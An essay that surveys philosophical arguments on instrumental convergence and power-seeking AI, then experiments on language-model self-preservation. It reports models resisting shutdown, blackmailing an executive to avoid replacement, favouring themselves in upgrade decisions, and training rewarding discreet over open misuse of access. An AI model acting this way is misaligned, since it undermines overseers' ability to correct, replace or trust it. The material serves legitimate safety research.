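Gallow asks what a rational agent called Sia would choose if we knew nothing about her desires. Her desires assign a number to every complete way the world could go, including what she does. He draws these numbers independently at random, with the same expected value for every world and equal chances of falling above or below it. In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them destroys her.

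With three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. If an act might lead to many different worlds, its expected utility is an average of their values, which tends to be middling. If the values follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This is 1 for a single certain world, 0.71 for two equally likely worlds and 0.5 for four. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be either the best or the worst. The bias can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's chances of choosing the three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

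Sia is also biased towards acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize, or wait and take one of nine others, offered one per day over the next nine days. Today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being the best, so she will probably wait.

A similar argument supports keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep her desires and choose between A and B, or change them, after which she would certainly choose A. If she also cares whether her desires change, she is comparing one possible world with the better of two others. If the values she assigns to these three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

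Gallow finds no general bias towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, which are self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Sia may be unable to predict what she would do with an enhanced mind, so enhancement could leave more to chance. Having more choices can also mean risking death. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans start with roulette, so she will probably play.

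A commenter on Gallow's draft argued that, in a long enough series of choices, most agents with random desires would start by improving technology or gathering resources, because these give them more control later. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases. More plans may start that way, but they may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The commenter objected that Gallow's equal odds apply to two complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about how the best plans start. Any two plans of a million steps each could have equal odds of being the better one, even if nearly all the best plans started by improving technology. The commenter also proposed a case with neither bias, in which technology only multiplies each action's effect by ten.

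Whether technology helps in that case depends on Gallow's assumption that the values of different worlds are independent, which other commenters also questioned. Suppose Sia can make either of two small changes or either of two large ones. If the four resulting worlds have independent values, the best one is equally likely to come from a small change or a large one. But if the small changes lead to worlds so similar that she values them equally, a large change is best two times in three. People usually value similar worlds similarly. If AI agents do too, Gallow's model understates how useful larger effects are.

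### Where power can't rank the options

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about goals. His agents face a branching series of choices and chance events, and can value the final outcomes in any way. He assumes that the distribution over utility functions is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely a utility function is, and *regular*, meaning that it gives every region of possible utility functions some probability. He also excludes agents that value all outcomes equally. A "random agent" is one whose utility function is drawn from any such distribution.

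A ranking of situations is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. He compares four ways in which situation X could give more power than situation Y:

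| X gives more power than Y if it offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| All of Y's lotteries and some others | Strict |
| All of Y's lotteries, with room to shift the odds in any direction | Absolute |
| All of Y's lotteries after relabelling the outcomes, and some others | Weak |
| All of Y's lotteries after relabelling, with room to shift the odds in any direction | Strict |

Suppose Y gives a one-third chance each of coffee, tea and water, while X lets the agent move up to 0.1 of the probability from any drink to any other. If the agent values the drinks at 1, 0.5 and 0, Y is worth 0.5 and X is worth 0.6. To get X instead of Y, the agent would accept up to a one-in-six risk of ending up with water. Gallow complains that if "power" means an ability the agent can have without giving anything up, it is useful only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are. The example partly answers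 this complaint, because it shows that Tarsney's agents will accept a risk of a worse outcome to get power.

Tarsney argues that survival gives an agent more power, because a living agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. This seems to be the main reason he is more favorable to Bostrom's list than Gallow is. Gallow lets Sia care about whether she is alive, so being dead and being alive but idle are different worlds, and neither option includes the other. Tarsney's assumption that the two lotteries are the same suits an agent that cares only about its task.

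However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations can be even weakly convergent. With four outcomes, his proof compares these two situations:

- **Veto:** the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3.
- **Boost:** the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6.

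An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It gets 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, and gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Some symmetric and regular distributions consist almost entirely of the first kind of agent, and others almost entirely of the second. We therefore can't say which situation a random agent would probably choose without knowing more about the distribution its goals are drawn from.

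An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Absolute power is worth 1 to both kinds of agent, so neither would prefer any other situation, and near-absolute power is almost as good. But they would accept different risks to get it. If each has the boost and would get 0 after a failed attempt to seize power, the agent that is hard to please would try if its chance of success was above 1/2, while the other would need a chance above 5/6. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about superhuman agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. We may learn little from it about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can get close to such power and pursuing it is risky.

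Even absolute power doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't defer. If the hospital's managers want to switch their assistant off and it won't let them, its power to stay on depends on their being unable to stop it.

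## Whether agents will pursue what would be useful to them

The hospital's assistant may be able to stop the managers from switching it off, and may expect shorter waits if it does, but it could still let them. Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- *Goal realisation:* power and a few other things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
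- *Goal pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers that agents will pursue something from the claim that it would help them achieve their goals. Thorstad objects that an agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the rest for one of them. He has no doubt that more money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does hope to be paid every month, so he pursues money to some degree. But very few people seek control over all of humanity, and he thinks most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

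The example shows that the inference can fail, but not that it will fail for AI agents. Thorstad would not commit the robbery because he has scruples, but an assistant that cared only about average waits would have none. Inferring that agents will pursue what would be useful to them therefore requires assumptions about how they choose, what helps their goals, where those goals come from, and what else they value.

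### Coherence and expected utility

If capable agents maximise expected utility, they will seize power whenever that serves their goals best on average. The usual reason for expecting them to be maximisers is the coherence argument. According to this argument, any other agent is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. For example, Omohundro's traveller keeps driving between three cities because her preferences run in a circle. Advanced agents would presumably avoid such losses, so they would act as expected-utility maximisers.

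Thornley (2023) objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem supports the starting claim, although people have cited several. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, but their theorem does not concern dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete.

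Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between the two would choose the egg if a dollar were added to it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and she cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

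She could end up a dollar poorer by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, then swapping the album for the egg alone. She can avoid being exploited this way by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She then keeps the album, which she is happy to do because she doesn't prefer the egg. Thornley argues that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* also rejects the argument that advanced AI must act like an expected-utility maximiser to avoid exploitation.

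A more modest version of the argument is still defensible. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that advanced AI might not be coherent, but finds "non-zero pressure" towards coherence in systems that already have some goals, because incoherence puts what they value at risk. It is unclear how strong this pressure is, or whether it would close a harmless gap like the one between the egg and the album.

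Even a perfect maximiser might be harmless. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses an objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, which begins by observing that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that only twitches, for example, maximises a utility function that ranks those exact twitches highest. So knowing that an agent is a maximiser doesn't help us predict its behaviour until we know what its utility depends on. The worry that agents will seek power applies only to those that care about results in the world, such as waiting times.

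The argument that agents will pursue what is useful to them doesn't require a perfect maximiser. An agent can have no preference between an egg and an album and still prefer a finished task to an unfinished one. Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility functions and assumes only that an agent plans towards objectives using a model of the world. Thornley's criticism removes the supposed guarantee that every advanced AI will be a maximiser, but it doesn't affect Carlsmith's assumption.

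### Whether vast resources help with almost any goal

Most philosophers accept that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, calls this view *promotionalism* and accepts it. For example, he has a reason to put up his umbrella if that will help him stay dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. However, he denies that trying to get extreme levels of resources promotes almost every goal.

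His argument turns on what "promotes" means. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but more likely than what? It can't always be more likely than if the agent did nothing. Sharadin imagines Artie, who will get a job at Princeton only if he does nothing after applying. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is to compare particular actions. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes goal G if and only if

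P(G | φ) > P(G | ψ)

How alarming the conclusion is depends on which choices agents are likely to face. Whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. But that should worry his neighbours only if he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, almost any agent does better with extreme resources than with none, but agents will rarely have to choose between the two, and Sharadin suggests that a basic income would be enough to spare them that choice. The comparison that matters for judging the danger is between extreme and moderate resources, and for many goals extreme resources are no better. Someone is as likely to get a stick of gum from the corner shop with $1 as with $1 million, and extreme wealth would defeat the goal of being middle class.

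He also considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like what the goal describes. Owning more resources doesn't by itself bring an agent closer to having counted all the sand on a beach. But this account leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by a useful step. Its defenders usually combine it with an account based on probability, which again requires comparing particular actions.

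Sharadin's argument is harder to defend for open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi. He replies that even if having vast resources is better than having moderate ones, pursuing them may not be, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail disastrously. That is right for many agents. But he measures how well an action promotes a goal by the probability that the goal is satisfied, which suits the gum example better than the pi example. If every digit counts equally, and vast resources would yield 1,000 times as many digits as moderate ones, the pursuit is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1 in 1,000, even if failure means no digits.

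His other reply is stronger, because Bostrom would have to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have open-ended goals, and an argument meant to hold for almost any goal can't assume that. In practice, developers may give agents such goals anyway, because customers want agents that run departments and companies indefinitely. These jobs fall between the gum and pi examples, since the assistant can always try to shorten the average wait a little more, but can't reduce it below zero.

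Sharadin thinks his argument also applies to power and influence. It is less reassuring about shutdown, because the managers give the assistant a choice when they try to switch it off. It can let them or stop them, and if stopping them would serve its goal better, it has an instrumental reason to do so even on Sharadin's account.

### What training does to the odds

An AI's goals aren't random, because developers train it on human writing and correct it when it behaves badly, which is why Thorstad doubts that it could easily have ended up with a shuffled version of its values. Carlsmith considers a related objection, that people seek power because evolution often selected for it directly, and that AI systems won't share this history. He answers that the argument rests on how useful power is to an agent with a goal, not on a resemblance to people. But he takes seriously a stronger form of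 the objection, that developers, unlike evolution, can try to train systems that don't seek power, and might find it fairly easy.

According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, training can also encourage power-seeking. Seeking power often leads to results that developers reward, so if they penalise only the power-seeking they notice, they may end up rewarding agents that seek power discreetly.

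Imagine that an agent finishes 70% of its tasks with the access it has, and 90% if it takes access it shouldn't have. A finished task scores 1, and each time its overseers notice the extra access, it loses 1:

| Behaviour | How often overseers notice | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within its access | – | 0.7 |
| Takes access openly | 9 times in 10 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Takes access discreetly | 1 time in 10 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

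Training would remove the open version and favour the discreet one. If overseers noticed discreet behaviour three times in ten, that behaviour would average 0.6, and training would instead favour an agent that stayed within its access. Thorstad mentions a simple agent that did something similar. Its designers rewarded it for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them.

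The fact that training selects goals doesn't by itself favour either side. Training on human text and careful feedback probably makes most goals far better than random ones. But rewarding results can select for goals and habits that a random draw would seldom produce, including concealment.

### Whether other values outweigh the gain

An agent could want power and still want other things more. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc points out that Bostrom's thesis leaves open how much power agents will seek and what they will give up for it. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always pursue more. Svarc is replying to Cappelen and colleagues, who appealed to instrumental convergence to argue that AI may destroy humanity. He thinks they need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power would be an AI's best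 way to achieve everything it wants, all things considered, even if this destroyed humanity. He calls this claim *Instrumental Power Risk*. He adds that more capable agents might have more varied goals, including deferring to people or avoiding violence.

Ordinary misalignment doesn't establish this stronger claim. As Thorstad says, a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but hardly a threat to humanity. He describes two more serious kinds. Suppose an agent's goals assign 1,000 points to controlling humanity, and people would want it to subtract 1,000,000 for disempowering them. An agent that subtracted only 100 would take control. Thorstad calls this *catastrophic underweighting*. An agent that subtracted the full 1,000,000 would hold back, but it would take control if its goals were so open-ended that control was worth 10 million points. He calls this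 *rapid swamping*. He thinks the known failures of current systems are far less serious than either.

Carlsmith accepts that most people don't seem especially hungry for power. He attributes this partly to their ethics and partly to their circumstances, since their abilities are close to those of their peers, and laws and social pressure restrain them. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. For a system much more capable than people, more kinds of power might be as easy to get as the cheque.

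This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human modesty disproves instrumental convergence. It doesn't fully answer the bank robbery example, because Thorstad would refuse to rob a bank even if it were easy, and collecting the cheque, unlike robbery, harms nobody. Whether an AI would also refuse depends on how firmly it would hold values like his when the gain is large and nobody can punish it.

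A system might also have a bad objective but never consider seeking power to achieve it. Carlsmith's example is an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. It could do this without hacking into more computers or stopping anyone from taking it off the grid. Training might reinforce planning habits that avoid such steps. But the system would then have to understand that power would help it and consistently ignore this, which seems to Carlsmith like "a delicate dance". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, suggested to him that people rarely consider plans involving murder. Carlsmith thinks this is partly because murder usually wouldn't help them, and expects they would consider it more often when it would.

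### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report contains one of the most careful arguments that power-seeking AI could cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world. And those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. Thorstad identifies the premises about alignment and power-seeking as the ones that lean on instrumental convergence:

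| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Does it rest on instrumental convergence? |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | No |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | No |
| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | Yes, because power helps with so many useful goals |
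| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | Yes |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | Partly, if systems resist shutdown |
| That is an existential catastrophe | No |

In April 2021, Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He estimated each premise's probability assuming the ones above it were true, so the probabilities multiply. Halving his probabilities for the two premises marked "Yes" would cut his original estimate to 1.25%.

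Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is narrower than Bostrom's. It applies only to systems that already plan strategically towards a problematic objective, and he predicts that, by default, they will seek power in unintended ways in at least some situations. He presents this as an empirical claim that allows for exceptions, so it doesn't require goals to be random or every agent to be a maximiser. It does require that the agent's planning and strategic awareness be robust, and he names this as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

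Carlsmith argues that people would build such planners mainly because they would be useful. He would find it very reassuring if other kinds of system could do the same jobs. He also thinks planning may appear unintentionally if developers optimise systems hard enough for other things. He quotes Yudkowsky's observation that natural selection, which does not plan, optimised for reproduction so hard that it produced humans, who do plan.

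Selecting agents for success at long, difficult tasks makes them more likely to pursue what would be useful to them. Consider a task with 200 steps, each with a 1% chance of an obstacle that ends the attempt. A system that follows a fixed script finishes 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of the time. One that can get around 90% of obstacles finishes 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, of the time. Developers who keep the systems that finish will therefore keep those that can detect obstacles and get around them. Such a system might treat a missing password, or an operator who wants to stop it, as another obstacle.

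OpenAI saw a simple form of this when it trained teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both sides learned to control movable blocks and ramps, though neither was rewarded for doing so, and the hiders locked up ramps that the seekers would otherwise have used. Carlsmith notes that it isn't clear how much planning was involved, and that nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

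A system that has learned to overcome obstacles hasn't necessarily learned to treat people as obstacles. Developers can include interruptions in training and reward the system for accepting them. Carlsmith acknowledges that there is less reason to expect power-seeking from a system that learned to get results without any visible power-seeking. But that lesson might not carry over to situations unlike those in training, especially ones where power is easy to take.

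Thorstad's catastrophic goal pursuit claim is also about a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only some to be dangerous. If 100 independently trained systems each had a 1% chance of seeking power dangerously, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. Real systems aren't independent, since thousands of copies may share one model and its faults. And one system that seeks power may not get far, because people and other systems can oppose it. If only some agents are dangerous, Carlsmith has to rely more heavily on the premise that their power-seeking will grow beyond control.

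### Managing instrumental goals

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that instrumental goals are normal features of advanced AI systems, which people should manage rather than treat as failures to eliminate. He draws on Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts: an oak grows by its own nature, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people made it and use it that way. Fourie regards AI systems as complicated artefacts whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment. When people want a system to pursue an end for a long time, certain conditions become necessary for achieving it, which Aristotle called *hypothetical necessity*. For example, an assistant that has to keep waiting times low all year needs electricity, access to records, and some way of staying in service.

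Fourie also allows that behaviour can look like the pursuit of an instrumental goal but arise by accident from the way training, users' requests and computer systems interact. For example, an assistant might leave copies of itself running because of a quirk in the hospital's backup software, and deleting them wouldn't interfere with any plan it had.

This view fits ordinary instrumental goals well, since an assistant with none would be useless. It would never ask for a login or report that a server was about to fail. But a means can help achieve an end without being necessary to it. Keeping waits low may require a working assistant, but not this particular one. The managers can welcome its requests for more nurses and still treat any attempt to block the off switch as a failure. Even if instrumental goals are normal, it remains unclear which of them people can safely tolerate, and whether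 people could still manage a system more capable than they are.

### Which version each side accepts

Few people in this debate deny that some power is useful for many goals. Omohundro and Bostrom also accept that agents will pursue what is useful to them, and expect many intelligent agents to seek power unless something prevents it. Carlsmith accepts this for strategic planners with problematic objectives, and treats catastrophic power-seeking as a serious possibility rather than something that follows from the nature of goals. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the instrumental convergence thesis, but expects it to predict little except about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

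Thorstad wouldn't be surprised if AI agents tried to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, and he rejects only the inference that this would lead to catastrophe. Svarc grants, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will seek some power, but not that they will seek it at humanity's expense. Sharadin accepts that agents have reason to do whatever promotes their goals and that some goals would be very dangerous, but he denies that almost all goals would be.

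## How current models act when their own continuation is at stake

Suppose the hospital's managers announce that they will replace their assistant on Friday, and the assistant replies with five reasons to keep it. The reply counts as self-preservation because it tends to keep the assistant running, but we can't tell from it why the assistant wrote it. Researchers have now put language models in many situations like this one, and they mostly agree about what the models did but not about why.

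### Four explanations

The assistant might argue for staying on because it can't shorten waits once it is off, which is the task-based reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. It might instead have a survival drive and value its own existence whether or not waits get shorter.

The model might also be imitating its training text, which includes many stories about AIs that resist being switched off. The managers' announcement reads like the start of such a story. Or the model might be confused, because the managers told it to keep waits low and then told it to stop, without saying which instruction takes priority.

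| Explanation | Resistance should stop when | Resistance should continue when |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from a task | The task is done, or a trusted successor will finish it | Shutdown would harm the task and nothing ranks above the task |
| Survival drive | The model values something else more | The task is done, or a successor will finish it |
| Imitation of stories | The situation stops resembling a story, or the model has learned different stories | The character would resist, even with nothing to gain |
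| Confusion over instructions | The instructions say which comes first | The instructions still conflict |

An experiment can only separate two explanations if they predict different results in it. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes this precise for the first two. An agent with a survival drive maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × aliveₜ

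where aliveₜ is 1 if the agent is running at time t and 0 if it isn't. An agent that survives only for the sake of its task maximises the same sum with its reward at time t in place of aliveₜ. Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 1 for every hour it runs, and nothing afterwards. The two sums are then identical, and the managers could watch it for years without learning which one it maximises. If it also earned rewards for its successor's work, the sums would differ, and only the agent with the survival drive would object to Friday's replacement.

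More than one explanation can be true. Imitation explains where a behaviour came from, so a model could acquire a survival drive from stories.

### When instructions put shutdown first

The clearest evidence for confusion comes from a 2025 reanalysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and their colleagues at Google DeepMind. They re-examined an experiment in which another group had reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The DeepMind team varied what it told Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around before complying.

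| What Gemini 2.5 Pro faced | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown during the task, with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| An earlier instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| An instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

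OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate in each of those conditions is probably below 0.3%.

These results count against a strong survival drive. Such a drive should have appeared once the task was finished, or when the model learned it was about to be wiped. A weak drive could still exist, because clear instructions might outweigh it. The results also don't distinguish confusion from reasoning about a task. A model that reasons from its instructions will accept shutdown if those instructions put shutdown first, and it has no reason to resist once its work is done.

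Gemini may not have treated the threat as real either. In 89% of its failures in the 84% condition, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. If it treated the task as a puzzle, getting around the notice might have been its attempt at the right answer.

The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. The group behind the original experiment had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance without eliminating it. The DeepMind team tested those instructions too and found them less effective than its own. It concluded that the environment was too sensitive to wording to provide much evidence about a survival drive, but that ambiguous instructions could still cause harmful accidents.

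### "Narrow" and "general" instrumental convergence

A critic objected that the team had missed what makes shutdown resistance interesting. The critic argued that the model had worked out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. It then followed an explicit instruction to allow shutdown because, for now, it prioritises following instructions over finishing the task. The critic expected that telling a model to allow shutdown would fix that behaviour but not others, such as reporting its user to the government.

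Nanda replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the *narrow* kind, the model resists shutdown because it would prevent a specific task the model has been given. In the *general* kind, training has made the model try to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override this. He thought instruction-following and narrow convergence fully explained the results. The experiment didn't rule out general convergence, but he no longer counted the results as evidence for it.

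The critic didn't accept that these were different dangers. Survival is a convergent goal because it helps with so many tasks, so a model could work this out separately in every conversation without having a lasting goal of its own. A million copies of the hospital's assistant, each with a different task, could all find reasons to keep running.

Nanda agreed that this was where they differed. He argued that if developers can set a model's goal in each conversation, they can also set limits that override it, such as never doing anything its creators would disapprove of if fully informed. He was much more worried about models that acquire long-term goals nobody gave them. But he conceded that a general instruction to obey the user's intent probably wouldn't have stopped the resistance in this experiment, because the user's intent was unclear to the model.

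The distinction matters because the hospital's managers can fix a bad instruction by rewriting it, but they can't do the same with a goal that their assistant acquired in training. But the critic is right that narrow convergence is still instrumental convergence. Managers who rely on instructions also have to anticipate each bad shortcut or find a general rule that works. An experiment that trained a goal into a model, instead of writing it in the prompt, would provide better evidence about the danger Nanda worries about.

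### Blackmail without a conflict of goals

The fictional blackmail test that Kutasov and colleagues later used comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. In many versions, the model had an explicit goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, which gave it a task-based reason to resist replacement. The researchers therefore tried a version with no explicit goal and no conflict. In that version, the company planned to replace the model only because the new one performed better, and the model could read that its replacement had the same goals.

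Most of the models still blackmailed the executive. This is hard to explain as sound reasoning from their task, because the shutdown calculation given earlier favors replacement by a better successor with the same goals.

The models' written reasoning suggested several causes. Some models didn't think about the replacement in any detail and argued that removing them must be bad for the company because they had been good for it. Others doubted that the new model really had the same goals, or distrusted the executive because of his affair. Some simply made statements such as "Self-preservation is critical", or invented an ethical rule that permitted it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up, and thought it was probably a combination.

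A survival drive would explain the result, but so would imitation if the model treats the test as a dramatic story, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect. Researchers could distinguish the two by keeping the threat and removing the drama. For example, they could let the model delay its replacement by leaving a routine form unsigned. A model with a survival drive would still have a reason to delay, but one that was only continuing a story would probably sign.

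An informal rerun of the published code tested five later models, with 10 runs for each combination of model, scenario and goal. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved, while Gemini 3.0 Pro misbehaved most. Repeated warnings against causing harm did little to stop the models that misbehaved, but ranked lists of priorities worked better the more specific they were. This fits the confusion explanation, though the stricter lists also forbade particular excuses for harm, so they did more than clear up an ambiguity.

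### One decision in two roles

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little about how it will act. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. Later training could just as easily teach a model to deny that desire without changing how it acts.

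In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's advice on replacing an AI system changed with which system it was assigned to be. They generated 1,000 upgrade decisions, each with test scores for the system in use and a proposed replacement. The replacement's average score was always higher, by up to 5 percentage points. Each of 23 models faced every decision twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. A model counted as biased on a decision if it recommended itself in both roles.

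Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of decisions. The rate was 77.7% for a non-reasoning version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2, 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fuller breakdown for some of the models, whose figures differ slightly from the averages above, includes the decisions on which a model argued against its own role:

| Model | Keeps the old system in both roles | Upgrades in both roles | Favours itself in both roles | Favours the other system in both roles |
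|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.2% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2.5% | 63.3% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |

A model that tossed a coin each time would score 25% in every column. Qwen's 33.2% is not far above that, but its 1.0% in the last column shows that it wasn't guessing. Claude seems less impartial than its 3.5% suggests, because it argued against its own role in almost a quarter of decisions.

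Migliarini and colleagues found the same thing when they used the models' real names and test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any competitor, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%. Migliarini and colleagues point out that a model may rarely resist replacement because it weighs the evidence or because it gives way to everyone.

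The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2 points better. Keeping the old system is often sensible in that case, because switching has drawbacks. To check this, the researchers added a neutral role, in which the model compared two other systems. In that role, the model often kept the old system when the gap was small but usually chose the upgrade when it was larger. Biased models in the old system's role still resisted replacement at the larger gap.

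The comparison also suggests that the bias comes mainly from being cast as the system in use. Qwen3-30B-Instruct agreed with its own neutral verdict about 87% of the time as the replacement, but only 32% of the time as the system in use. Models defending the old system often brought up integration costs or reliability, which the prompt hadn't mentioned, and dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. In a variant where the old system was more likely to write malicious code, Qwen3-30B-Instruct was still biased in 78% of decisions, while gpt-oss-20b's rate of biased decisions fell from 55% to 37%.

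Longer reasoning reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot, and the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 85.6% to 41.6% when it could reason before answering. Reasoning may help a model separate the test scores from its role, or guess what the researchers want. Telling Qwen3-30B-Thinking that it was in an evaluation lowered its rate from 33.2% to 19.7%, though its results varied a lot between runs. When the researchers suppressed signs of test awareness inside two models, which they couldn't do with Claude, the bias did not increase, so test awareness probably wasn't hiding much bias in those two.

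The benchmark, though, probably measures role-play rather than self-preservation. The old and new systems exist only in the prompt, so neither answer threatens the model. GPT-5.2 argued for whichever system it had been told it was, but a drive to preserve GPT-5.2 itself would give it no reason to prefer either one.

The neutral role can't show whether the threatened identity or having a side to defend explains the result, because it removes both. A better control would have the model speak for the company that sells the old system, then for the one that sells the new system. If its answers changed just as often, taking sides would be enough to explain the result.

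Role-play could still cause trouble at the hospital, because the managers also use a prompt to tell their assistant what it is. But the remedy would be different. When the researchers told Qwen3-30B-Instruct that it should accept replacement, its rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1%, and the reasoning version's rate fell from 33.2% to 3.2%. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system helped too. A model that is working out what its role requires can respond to both changes, so these responses don't reveal a hidden wish to live.

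The benchmark and the blackmail scenario measure different things. GPT-5.2 behaved well in every run of the informal blackmail test but was one of the most biased models on the benchmark. Recommending that a company keep an old system is a much smaller offence than blackmail, and a model may have learned to avoid only the more serious one.

### SurvivalBench and its "inner thoughts"

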